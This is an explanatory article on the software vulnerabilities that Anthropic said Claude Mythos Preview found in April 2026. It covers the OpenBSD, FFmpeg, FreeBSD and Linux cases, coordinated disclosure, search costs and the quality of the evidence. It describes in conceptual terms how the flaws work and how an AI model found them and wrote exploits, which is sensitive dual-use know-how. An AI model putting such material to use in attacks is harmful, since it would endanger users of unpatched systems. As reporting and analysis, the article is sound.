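# The zero-day vulnerabilities Anthropic disclosed with Claude Mythos Preview

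## What Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws unknown to the developers of the affected software. The company said they included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that the oldest had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic gave details of only a few. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access to a group of companies and other organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

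Anthropic published three documents that day. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) is the general announcement and names no individual authors. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the technical account. It names seven people first (Nicholas Carlini, Newton Cheng, Keane Lucas, Michael Moore, Milad Nasr, Vinay Prabhushankar and Winnie Xiao), followed by 19 more in a list that Anthropic updated on 9 April. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) is a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests, to which Anthropic made small corrections on 8 April. The magazine Fortune had already revealed the model's existence in March, after Anthropic made a draft blog post public by mistake (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

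### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to gain something they should not have, such as another person's data or control of a machine. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's developers did not know about when somebody found it. Once a flaw is public, usually with a fix (a patch), it is a known or "N-day" vulnerability. Known vulnerabilities stay dangerous until users install the fix, and Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to them. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw. Many flaws never lead to one because modern systems have several layers of defence. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find flaws and write exploits for some of them.

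The flaws in the announcement mostly have one of three effects:

- Denial of service: an attacker can make a machine or program crash or stop responding. The OpenBSD flaw had this effect.
- Remote code execution: an attacker can run their own commands on somebody else's machine over a network. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, gave an outsider without an account complete control of a server.
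- Local privilege escalation: an ordinary user of a machine can gain full control of it. Anthropic reported several such cases in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers.

Severity is a judgement of a flaw's possible impact, rated low, medium, high or critical, and assessors can disagree. *About this dashboard* (2026), the glossary of Anthropic's public disclosure pages, distinguishes ratings by the model, by an outside security firm and by the maintainers, the people responsible for the software. At the launch, most findings had only the model's rating.

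Security workers refer to individual flaws by their CVE numbers, such as CVE-2026-4747 for the FreeBSD flaw. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* describes CVE as a list of publicly disclosed flaws, with one record for each. According to the CVE Program, more than 400 partner organisations in 40 countries assign the numbers. Maintainers who use the code-hosting site GitHub can also publish a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), which has its own identifier, so one flaw may have both. Some maintainers ship a fix and publish neither, so the number of CVE records can understate the number of repairs. Because the list covers only public flaws, nobody could have used it in April to check the 99% that Anthropic was still keeping secret.

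The secrecy follows from an older industry practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder of a flaw tells the maintainer or vendor privately and publishes the details only after a fix exists or a deadline has passed. Publishing sooner would let attackers use the flaw while every user was still exposed. Users who haven't updated remain at risk even after a fix is released, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw in the old version. Under its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic therefore plans to wait again after the patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to update.

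### What Anthropic described and what it only counted

The launch documents describe some findings in much more detail than others. Carlini and colleagues named the software and explained the error in three cases: the OpenBSD flaw, the FreeBSD flaw and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play and convert video. They also named the Linux kernel, but discussed its new flaws mostly in general terms because most were unpatched or only just patched. To demonstrate the model's abilities on Linux, they used flaws that other people had found and that had been public, with patches, for over a year. Those demonstrations are evidence of the model's skill at writing exploits, but they don't add to the count of zero-days.

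Anthropic described a larger group of findings only by the type of software and the effect, without product names or technical details. These include flaws in web browsers, closed-source operating systems, smartphones, web applications, and a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps different customers' systems apart on a shared cloud server. The group also includes several weaknesses in cryptography libraries, although one of them became public on the day of the launch. For some of these findings, Carlini and colleagues published a hash commitment, a short fingerprint computed from a secret document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the fingerprint, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it matches.

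Anthropic reported "thousands" of further high- and critical-severity flaws, but did not list the affected projects or break the total down by product.

Anthropic worded that number in more than one way. Near the top of its announcement, it put the number of high-severity flaws in the thousands and added that there were "some in every major operating system and web browser", which would be true even if each had only one. Further down, the same page describes thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, "in every major operating system and every major web browser", which a hurried reader could take to mean thousands in each. The technical account supports only the weaker claim that there were some in each. It also has a small inconsistency about exploits. Its introduction refers to every major operating system, while a later passage, after the cases of FreeBSD and Linux, refers to "most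 other" major ones.

The total was also partly a projection. Contractors had by then reviewed 198 of the model's reports and mostly agreed with its severity ratings. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this agreement held for the rest, they would have over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity, though they acknowledged that they could not be certain. The 99% figure is similarly imprecise, because in one place they describe the remaining 1% as a share of "potential vulnerabilities", a wider group than confirmed ones.

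### How the search worked

Anthropic began scanning in February 2026 with an early version of the model, according to its disclosure dashboard as of 22 May (Anthropic, 2026). That fits the system card, which gives 24 February as the date staff first received the model for general internal use. The launch therefore came about six weeks after the scanning began.

Most of the targets were open-source projects, whose code anyone may read. Carlini and colleagues put a copy of a project on an isolated system with no internet connection and asked the model in general terms to look for a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test its hypotheses, and either wrote a bug report or stated that it had found nothing. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different parts of a project, partly so that they would not all report the same bug. Another copy then checked each report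 and filtered out bugs that were real but trivial. The researchers wrote that in almost all cases no human intervened between the first request and the finished report. They also examined some closed-source products, offline and under the rules of the vendors' bug bounty programmes, which invite outsiders to report flaws.

This produced a list of candidates, which are possible vulnerabilities that no person had yet checked. The next step was triage, in which a person reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. Anthropic hired professional security contractors for this and sent them the most severe candidates first. A candidate that they confirm counts as a true positive. Triage was meant to spare maintainers a flood of bad reports, but people could not check reports nearly as fast as the model could write them. Anthropic gave the length of this process as the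 reason so few of the flaws had a patch by 7 April.

Anthropic also had a scientific reason to test the model on real software. Mythos Preview had reached the top of most of the standard tests that Anthropic used for hacking skill. Those tests also tend to reuse known flaws, which a model may remember from its training data. When Carlini and colleagues had the model work on some old Linux flaws, in a few cases it referred to published descriptions of attacks. No description of an unreported flaw can be in the training data, so finding such a flaw is better evidence of ability.

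### Why most of the examples are memory-safety flaws

Most of the flaws that Anthropic described are memory-safety flaws, which are errors that let a program read or write memory it should not touch. A program might reserve space for 100 characters and then accept 150, so that the surplus overwrites whatever is stored next to it. Such errors can crash the program, leak private data or, in bad cases, let an attacker take control of the program. Programmers must prevent these errors themselves in languages such as C and C++, while "memory-safe" languages rule out most of them automatically. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls these flaws a serious risk to national security and critical infrastructure, and recommends memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive remedy.

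Carlini and colleagues gave four reasons for concentrating on memory-safety flaws, roughly in order of importance. First, operating systems, browsers and other critical programs are largely written in C and C++, so this is where the damage would be. Second, experts have audited that code so often that the easy bugs are gone, which makes finding the remaining ones a hard test. Third, memory-safety flaws are unusually easy to verify. A tool named AddressSanitizer checks a program as it runs and detects when it accesses memory it should not, so any error the tool confirms is real and not invented by the model. When the team sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, every one proved real. Fourth, the researchers had long experience with memory-safety flaws.

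The published examples are more credible because they are easy to check, but this also makes them less representative of the other findings. AddressSanitizer can confirm that a memory error exists, but not that an attacker could do anything serious with it, and Carlini and colleagues did not rate the FFmpeg flaw as critical. The tool also doesn't help with logic flaws, in which a program makes no memory error but allows something it should forbid, such as logging in without a password. The researchers found many of these too, but acknowledged that they could not validate them with the same near-certainty. A high rate of correct reports on memory errors in C code is therefore weak evidence about the rate in web applications.

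### Who received the model, and why the public did not

The launch partners in Project Glasswing were the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It said it withheld the model because the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. It expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, did not require it to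 withhold the model.

The programmer Simon Willison remarked in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the caution was justified in this case. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie accepted that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly, but objected that a private company was deciding alone whose infrastructure to protect first. In June, Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations. It also released a model of the same class to the public that month, with added safeguards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

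### The kinds of evidence

Almost everything known about the findings on 7 April came from Anthropic, though outsiders could check a little of it at once. Willison looked up the OpenBSD claim the same day and found a matching public patch notice, dated 25 March, for code from 27 years earlier. Cases like this are good evidence that the model can find real flaws that people had missed for decades. But Anthropic chose which cases to show, a selection Schneier and Lie compared to a highlight reel, so they are poor evidence about the thousands of others.

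Hash commitments cover some of the secret findings. They let Anthropic prove later that it held a certain document in April, but they prove nothing about the document's contents until the company releases it. Carlini and colleagues noted that the files "could be empty". Reviewed samples are better evidence about the total. If independent reviewers confirm most of the candidates they receive, most of the rest are probably real too, provided that the sample is representative. At the launch Anthropic published how often reviewers agreed with the model about severity. Schneier and Lie's main complaint was that it did not publish how often the model raised a false alarm.

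Controlled tests give several models the same task under the same conditions, so they can show whether Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors or competitors. But they are less realistic. One of Anthropic's own tests, for example, targeted a part of Firefox without some of the browser's usual defences. Reports from software vendors concern real products and come from engineers who know the code, but the vendors decide what to publish, and many received the model free from Anthropic.

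Public patch records, which include CVE records, security advisories and the change histories of open-source projects, depend least on Anthropic's word, because maintainers decide what to fix. However, they arrive late and omit vulnerabilities that are still secret. Maintainers' accounts add details missing from the records, especially how good the reports are and how much work they cause. Some of these accounts predate the announcement. Willison quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, who had observed that AI-generated bug reports were mostly worthless until recently, but became good and real within about a month. Kroah-Hartman was speaking of AI tools in general, so his remark is evidence of the wider trend but doesn't show how much Mythos Preview contributed to it.

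## The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw

Much of the attention in April 2026 went to the age of two flaws, a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg. Both were in widely used code that experts had examined many times. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a computer over a network. The FFmpeg flaw could crash a program that opened a malicious video, and Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily do more with it.

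### A missing check in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers are known for putting security first. Organisations often run it on firewalls and routers, which filter and direct network traffic. The project says its standard installation has had only two remotely exploitable holes in about 30 years, which made a flaw dating from the 1990s newsworthy.

The flaw was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. TCP splits data into numbered packets, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive so that the sender can resend the rest. In the original design, the receiver can only acknowledge an unbroken run of packets starting from the first. Suppose a computer sends packets 1 to 10 and only packet 3 goes missing. The receiver can acknowledge packets 1 and 2 but nothing later, so the sender resends packets 3 to 10. Selective acknowledgement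 (SACK) lets the receiver also report that it has packets 4 to 10, so the sender resends only packet 3. Engineers proposed SACK in 1996, and OpenBSD added it in 1998.

With SACK, the sending computer keeps a record of the gaps and updates it with numbers from the receiving computer. Those numbers may be wrong or malicious, so the kernel must check them before using them. OpenBSD's check was incomplete, so a remote attacker could send invalid acknowledgement data that crashed the kernel and, with it, the whole machine. According to Carlini and colleagues, this worked against any OpenBSD machine that responded to TCP traffic. They warned that attackers could crash machines repeatedly and might bring down company networks or core internet services.

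The OpenBSD flaw allowed denial of service. Neither Anthropic nor OpenBSD reported that an attacker could use it to run commands on the machine or take it over. Carlini and colleagues called it "the most critical vulnerability we discovered in OpenBSD", but they were ranking it against the model's other findings there, not giving it a severity rating of critical. The ranking implies that those other findings were less serious than a remote crash.

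In *OpenBSD 7.9*, a review for the German technology site heise, Michael Plura asked whether the OpenBSD flaw was as dramatic as Anthropic had presented it. He compared it to the "Ping of Death", a way of crashing computers over a network in the 1990s, and thought that probably nobody had ever used it in practice. He still found the discovery impressive and suggested that Anthropic deserved thanks.

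At least one team of professionals had looked for security flaws in the function that contained the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and missed it, so it did not survive merely because nobody read the code. In 2019 the security company Check Point studied OpenBSD's SACK code and found a different flaw. The OpenBSD developer tj (2019) announced in *OpenBSD Errata* that an attacker could use that flaw to slow a system down temporarily. Check Point Research described the function that processes SACK data in its write-up, including the function's check of incoming numbers against the state of the connection. Seven years later, Mythos Preview found that this check was incomplete.

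### OpenBSD's patch

OpenBSD fixed the flaw before Anthropic announced anything. In its patch notice for version 7.8, OpenBSD (2026) wrote that "TCP packets with invalid SACK options could crash the kernel." The notice for version 7.7 has the same wording, and both are dated 25 March 2026. The fix was probably public a few days earlier, because the developer bluhm (2026) announced patches for the SACK code in both versions on 20 March, in *OpenBSD Errata*, under a heading dated 21 March. Users therefore had 13 to 18 days to update before the launch on 7 April. Anthropic did not begin scanning until February, so OpenBSD must have released the fix within about seven weeks of the discovery.

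The notices do not name the finder or mention Anthropic, and neither does OpenBSD's list of changes for version 7.9, where the fix is one line among hundreds. OpenBSD does sometimes give such credit. For example, an entry for the remote-login program OpenSSH in its change log for 30 September 2026 acknowledges Claude and Anthropic's researchers.

Linking the March patch to Mythos Preview therefore depends on comparing OpenBSD's account with Anthropic's. The two agree on the component and the effect, and OpenBSD's published code change corrects the errors that Carlini and colleagues described, so there is little doubt that they concern the same flaw. The patch is independent evidence that the flaw existed and that the maintainers thought it worth fixing, but the claim that the model found it comes only from Anthropic.

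Plura pointed out that OpenBSD labelled the patch a "reliability fix". The project sorts its patches into reliability fixes and security fixes, and the label is more likely routine than a rebuff to Anthropic. On its patch page for version 7.7, OpenBSD also files a denial-of-service problem in another component under reliability, even though that problem has three CVE numbers. The developers seem to treat at least some crashes that an attacker can cause as reliability problems. An administrator who read the March notices would have seen an ordinary crash fix, with no hint that it would be in the news two weeks later.

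### A mistake from 2003 in FFmpeg

Nearly every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg. The flaw was in its decoder for H.264, one of the most common formats for compressed video.

The FFmpeg vulnerability is 16 years old, but the mistake behind it dates from 2003, when the developers first added H.264 support. The mistake was harmless until they reorganised the code in 2010, which turned it into a vulnerability. A flaw with this history is difficult to catch in review, because someone checking the 2010 change would have had to notice that it relied on a seven-year-old assumption that was no longer safe.

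The FFmpeg flaw lets a malicious video make the decoder write a few bytes outside its allocated memory, which crashes the program. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be challenging to turn the flaw into a working attack, and did not consider it critical in severity.

FFmpeg is also one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Much of the testing is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of randomly generated files and watches for crashes. Researchers have written papers on how to fuzz media libraries. The technology site PiunikaWeb (2026) repeated Anthropic's statement that automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem.

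A line of code can work correctly on almost every input and fail only when the program is in an unusual state. Running it five million times in ordinary states won't reveal the flaw, and random files may never produce the unusual one. Someone who reads the code can work out what the programmer assumed and check whether it always holds, and Mythos Preview works partly in this way. Carlini and colleagues took the FFmpeg case as a sign of a "qualitative difference" between language models and earlier methods. One flaw is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it does show that heavy fuzzing had missed at least one bug that a model could find.

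Carlini and colleagues also wrote that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the FFmpeg flaw. More precisely, nobody had reported it, and an attacker who found it would have had good reason to keep quiet. The same is true of the OpenBSD flaw.

### How FFmpeg responded

On the day of the launch or soon after, FFmpeg's official X account wrote that many companies talk about supporting open source but rarely contribute code, and then said of Anthropic that "there are real patches they sent". When a user asked why the project was not angry about sloppy AI-generated contributions, which have annoyed many maintainers, FFmpeg replied, "Because the patches appear to be written by humans."

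PiunikaWeb quoted both remarks but also wrote that the fixes "came from Claude Mythos Preview", which seems to conflict with the second remark. The two statements could both be true if the model found the flaws and Anthropic's staff wrote or reworked the patches. FFmpeg's reply describes how the patches looked but doesn't settle who wrote them. It does show that the maintainers received usable fixes along with the bug reports and were pleased to have them. The FFmpeg account did not comment on how serious the flaws were or how hard they had been to find.

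According to the news aggregator daily.dev's summary of an article in The Register, neither the OpenBSD flaw nor the FFmpeg flaw had a CVE number around the start of May, although OpenBSD had released its patch in March.

### What the searches cost

Carlini and colleagues published costs for both searches. A run here means one attempt by one copy of the model to find a flaw.

| | OpenBSD | FFmpeg |
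|---|---|---|
| Runs | About 1,000 | Several hundred |
| Total cost | Under $20,000 | About $10,000 |
| Average cost per run | Under $20 | About $14 to $33, if "several hundred" means 300 to 700 |
| Other findings | Several dozen | More flaws in the H.264, H.265 and AV1 code and elsewhere |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed, so anyone who wanted to find the flaw had to be ready to pay for many runs that found nothing. The fair price of the flaw is between two figures. If it were the only result that mattered, it cost almost $20,000. If all the findings count equally, and "several dozen" means about 40, each cost at most about $500 and took about 25 runs. The second calculation is generous, because the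 other findings were less serious and Anthropic did not describe them.

Each copy of the model concentrated on a different file, and the researchers started with the files that the model had rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, as most likely to contain an interesting bug. Most of the thousand runs probably didn't look at the SACK code, so one also can't conclude that the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting the flaw. Measuring how reliably the model finds it would require running the model on the right file many times and counting the successes, and the published total doesn't provide that count.

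The totals cover the model's runs but not the work people still had to do to check the reports, write and test the patches, and install them on the affected machines. Even so, $20,000 is a small sum for a thousand attempts to find flaws in an operating system known for its security. A software company, or a criminal group with access to a similar model, could afford to repeat such a search regularly.

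The researchers had found no false positives in the FFmpeg search, because they could confirm each memory error automatically. FFmpeg fixed three of the additional flaws in version 8.1. Many more were still going through coordinated disclosure in April, so outsiders could not yet judge how important they were.

### Two successes out of thousands

The OpenBSD case is enough to show that old, heavily examined code still contained flaws that a language model could find. The flaw has a public patch and a clear history, and there is evidence that professionals had studied the same function. Whether weaker or cheaper models could have found the same flaws is a separate question that requires controlled tests.

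The two cases are much less informative about how often such searches succeed, because Carlini and colleagues picked them as "particularly interesting" bugs. Estimating a success rate would require results for every project Anthropic searched, including those where the model found nothing important. The launch documents give the number of runs and the cost for OpenBSD and FFmpeg, but the search went well in both projects.

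Anthropic could also choose examples only from the few flaws that maintainers had already fixed. This favoured flaws with a quick, simple repair, such as the OpenBSD one, which took three lines of code. A more dangerous flaw might need a longer repair and so remain secret for months. The modest effects and great age of these two flaws are therefore weak evidence that the undisclosed ones were equally modest or equally well concealed.

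The findings in later entries of Anthropic's public disclosure ledger vary considerably, even within one project. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* concerns a flaw in FFmpeg's code for writing subtitles. Mythos Preview rated it critical, but the outside security firm rated it medium, two levels lower. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXSADDFE · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* concerns a flaw in the decoder for GoToMeeting recordings, a format that far fewer people use than H.264. Both the model and the firm rated that flaw high. Neither entry includes a rating from FFmpeg's maintainers.

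The two flaws are not a representative sample either. They are two of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported in 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities at that date.

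## The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw

An attacker could use the FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, to take complete control of a server over a network. That made it more serious than the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws, which could crash a machine or a program. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview both found the flaw and wrote a working attack without human help. Outsiders can check more of this case because FreeBSD, unlike OpenBSD, publicly credited Anthropic.

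### FreeBSD's advisory

The flaw affects FreeBSD servers that share files through NFS (Network File System), which lets other computers on a network use a server's files as if they were stored locally. NFS can use Kerberos to check who is connecting and encrypt the traffic. FreeBSD handles this with an optional kernel module, RPCSEC_GSS.

FreeBSD (2026) explained in its 26 March advisory that the module copied part of each incoming packet into a fixed-size area of memory without checking that it would fit. Any excess data overflowed into kernel memory, so an attacker who controlled that data could run commands with full control of the machine.

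The flaw affected all supported versions of FreeBSD, and the project released patches for 13.5, 14.3, 14.4 and 15.0 on the day of the advisory. It offered no workaround, but machines that had not loaded the module were unaffected. A library for ordinary programs contained the same error, although FreeBSD knew of no exposed programs in its base system.

The FreeBSD developer markj wrote the fix, which adds the missing length check. In *rpcsec_gss*, markj (2026) also identified the code change that introduced the error. Anthropic identified the same change and dated it to November 2008, which makes the flaw 17 years old.

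FreeBSD credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", without specifying which Claude model. Mythos Preview was still secret at the time. The flyingpenguin blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) questioned whether an older model had found the flaw. Carlini then wrote to its author in April to confirm that Mythos Preview had found it. As with the OpenBSD flaw, the attribution to Mythos Preview therefore depends on Anthropic's word.

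### Who could attack

Carlini and colleagues wrote that an attacker could gain complete control of the server "starting from an unauthenticated user anywhere on the internet". FreeBSD's advisory is inconsistent on this point. According to its problem description, the attacker did not have to authenticate first, but according to its impact section, the attack was possible "by an authenticated user" who could send packets to the NFS server.

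Anthropic was probably right that an attacker didn't need an account. markj wrote in the message accompanying the fix that the error let "an unauthenticated user" run code remotely, and Carlini had told FreeBSD the same in his private report. The phrase in the impact section looks like a drafting mistake.

FreeBSD repeated the mistaken phrase in the CVE record, MITRE's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026). CISA then scored the flaw at 8.8 out of 10, or "high", assuming that an attacker needed at least basic access. If the attacker needs none, the same formula gives 9.8, or "critical". The 2 April update that added CISA's score did not change FreeBSD's wording.

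Anthropic's description was too broad in other ways. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the flaw let anyone take over "a machine running NFS", but the machine also had to have the RPCSEC_GSS module loaded. Carlini knew this and had called the module "non-standard" in his report to FreeBSD. He had also told FreeBSD that some server settings made a remote attack harder. Anthropic released the report in June as part of *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, the flaw's entry in its disclosure ledger.

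The attacker also had to reach the server. Organisations usually keep file servers behind a firewall, so an attacker "anywhere on the internet" could reach only those that accepted NFS traffic from outside. Neither FreeBSD's advisory nor Carlini's report includes an estimate of how many servers met all these conditions. Many that did probably belonged to security-conscious organisations, since the module is meant to make NFS safer.

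### The order of events

FreeBSD published the flaw 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In between, the security company Calif used Claude to build its own exploit, which it described in *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell (CVE-2026-4747)* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 March | Anthropic privately reports two other FreeBSD flaws |
| 19 March | Anthropic privately reports CVE-2026-4747, and FreeBSD acknowledges the report |
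| 24 March | A FreeBSD developer writes the fix |
| 26 March | FreeBSD publishes the advisory and patches |
| 29 March | Calif builds an exploit |
| 31 March | Calif publishes its account |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 21 April | FreeBSD patches the other two flaws |
| 2 June | Anthropic publishes its reports on all three flaws |

CVE-2026-4747 was therefore a zero-day when the model found it but a known vulnerability by 7 April. flyingpenguin accused Anthropic of leaving out both the earlier patch and Calif's exploit, which is only partly fair. Carlini and colleagues did not give the patch date, but they called the flaw "now-public" and mentioned the exploit without naming Calif.

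Calif believed its case was "the first remote kernel exploit both discovered and exploited by an AI". By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview had already found and exploited the flaw, and Carlini attached working exploits to his report of 19 March, at least ten days before Calif began. FreeBSD's records confirm that Carlini reported the flaw before the advisory, but they do not mention the exploits.

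The hash commitment doesn't prove that Anthropic was first either. The ledger dates it to 20 March, but the document that was hashed includes a creation date of 14 May, so Anthropic cannot have computed the hash before then. Anthropic acknowledges on its dashboard that commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the hash. Better evidence comes from Calif, which mentioned that someone had privately shared another exploit for the flaw, also written by Claude. There is little reason to doubt that Anthropic was first, but no public record from March proves it.

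### What "fully autonomously" meant

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview found and exploited the flaw "fully autonomously", by which they meant that no human took part in either step after the initial request to find a bug. They used the same set-up as for OpenBSD, but also asked the model to write exploits so that they could report the most severe bugs first. The model worked through hundreds of files in the FreeBSD kernel over several hours before producing a working exploit.

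Carlini gave a slightly different account in his emails to flyingpenguin, as the blog summarised them. He wrote the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tasks and tools, by adapting one he had used for Linux. He also prepared a FreeBSD system and started the search. Mythos Preview found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. Carlini then started a separate scaffold for writing exploits, and the model again worked alone.

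If that summary is accurate, a person acted between the discovery and the exploit, which contradicts the literal wording of the launch post. The step was small, since starting a second program requires no insight into the flaw. But flyingpenguin reasonably argued that many readers would take "fully autonomously" to mean more autonomy than this. People also chose the target, built the tools and decided what to do with the result.

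In his report to FreeBSD's developers, Carlini said he had found the bug with a language model but had validated it himself, written the email himself and reproduced the attack on a fresh machine. He was still nervous, because it seemed that people would have caught such a simple error in such old code: "I'm like 99% sure I'm right but I feel a bit uneasy here." Anthropic's ledger lists no severity rating from an outside security firm, but FreeBSD's maintainers rated the flaw high, as the model had.

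### The comparison with Calif's exploit

To show what was new, Carlini and colleagues noted that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 could also exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance. They were referring to work by the company Calif. In the company's write-up, Ryan A. (2026) reported that the work took about eight hours, and that the model worked for about four of them. The person guiding it was away from the keyboard for much of that time.

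Calif published all 44 prompts it gave the model. Many were about the test machine or the write-up, but others influenced the exploit. The person prompting the model told it to work in stages, rejected ideas that an outside attacker could not have used, and pointed it to another exploit as an example. This was real help, though much of it was brief and casually worded.

The two efforts differed in more than the amount of help. Calif started from FreeBSD's advisory, so Opus 4.6 had information about which component was faulty and what kind of error to look for, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the flaw first. Opus 4.6 succeeded with guidance, but Calif did not report trying it without guidance, so its work does not show whether the older model would have failed alone. Measuring the gap would require running both models under the same conditions.

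Calif's result also shows the risk of patching late. Three days after FreeBSD released the fix, a small team had built a working attack with a model already on sale to the public. Administrators who waited a week to update were exposed to a published exploit.

### A similar flaw from 2007

A closely related flaw in MIT Kerberos became public before the FreeBSD flaw existed. CVELogic's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) reproduces the official description of the MIT flaw, published in September 2007. Both flaws were the same type of memory error in code for the same authentication protocol.

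According to the blog flyingpenguin, MIT and FreeBSD had both inherited the code from the University of Michigan. MIT fixed its copy in 2007, but FreeBSD added an unfixed copy the next year. The blog argued that Mythos Preview must have seen the old fix in its training data and that its discovery therefore "was actually just retrieval".

This is a serious objection to Anthropic's argument that the model cannot have memorised a zero-day. The argument holds for the FreeBSD flaw itself, but the model may well have read about the older, related flaw. The case is therefore weaker evidence that the model can recognise unfamiliar kinds of error.

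Calling the discovery "just retrieval" is an overstatement. The blog contained no evidence that the model had relied on the MIT fix, and an overflow of this kind is simple enough to recognise without it. Human reviewers also had access to the 2007 notice, yet nobody reported that FreeBSD had the same problem. Finding forgotten copies of old mistakes is useful to defenders even if it takes little originality.

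Carlini and colleagues also write that people tend to skip code when they assume that "obviously someone would have checked that before", while a model can search nearly every important file, including those an expert would consider a waste of time.

### Why the team tested the flaw

The FreeBSD case also shows why Anthropic asked the model for exploits and not just bug reports. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into software, can add a protection called a stack canary, which detects this type of overflow and stops the program before an attacker can take control. With a canary, the flaw would probably have allowed only a crash.

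FreeBSD builds its kernel with a version of this protection. Carlini and colleagues wrote that someone reading the source code might therefore have judged the flaw unexploitable. When the model tried to exploit it, the team learned that the protection didn't cover the faulty function. A reviewer who only read the code could have rated the flaw as a denial of service, when it allowed a complete takeover of the server.

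AddressSanitizer could not have corrected this misjudgement, but a working exploit could. Failing to write one would be much weaker evidence that a flaw is harmless, because a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

The missing protection also made the flaw easier to exploit. Calif said the work would have been harder on a modern Linux kernel, and Carlini and colleagues said the exploits they could discuss were among their simplest. The case is good evidence that Mythos Preview could carry out an attack from start to finish, but poor evidence of how it would perform against a better-defended system.

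### Two local flaws patched in April

Anthropic's dashboard lists two more FreeBSD vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-5398 and CVE-2026-6386. FreeBSD published advisories and patches for both on 21 April. As before, the flaws affected all supported versions, and FreeBSD credited Nicholas Carlini using Claude.

CVE-2026-5398 is in the code that manages terminals, the text interfaces through which users give commands. The kernel could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, and FreeBSD (2026) warned that a malicious program could exploit this to gain full control of the machine. CVE-2026-6386 is in the code for a memory-protection feature of modern Intel and AMD processors, and affects only FreeBSD's version for those processors. It could let an ordinary user overwrite memory that should have been off limits (FreeBSD, 2026).

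Both flaws are local and much newer than the NFS flaw. Carlini dated them to 2019 in his report, which Anthropic published in *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src*. He attached demonstrations in which a user with almost no privileges gained full control, including one that combined the two flaws.

Anthropic reported these flaws on 18 March, a day before the NFS flaw, but FreeBSD took 34 days to release patches for them, compared with seven for the NFS flaw. They were still secret on 7 April, and were probably among the additional FreeBSD vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues mentioned but did not describe that day. Anthropic gives the patch date as 20 April, a day before the advisories, perhaps because the fixes reached FreeBSD's development code first.

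Carlini reported the two flaws together, so Anthropic's ledger counts them as one finding with two CVE numbers. Its findings and CVE records therefore don't match one to one, even for flaws that the maintainers have patched and published.

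## The Linux kernel vulnerabilities

Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview combined Linux kernel flaws into nearly a dozen attacks, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. The model also found flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working attack. Outsiders can check only a little of this, because Anthropic's dashboard listed just two Linux CVE records by November 2026.

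### Why one flaw is seldom enough

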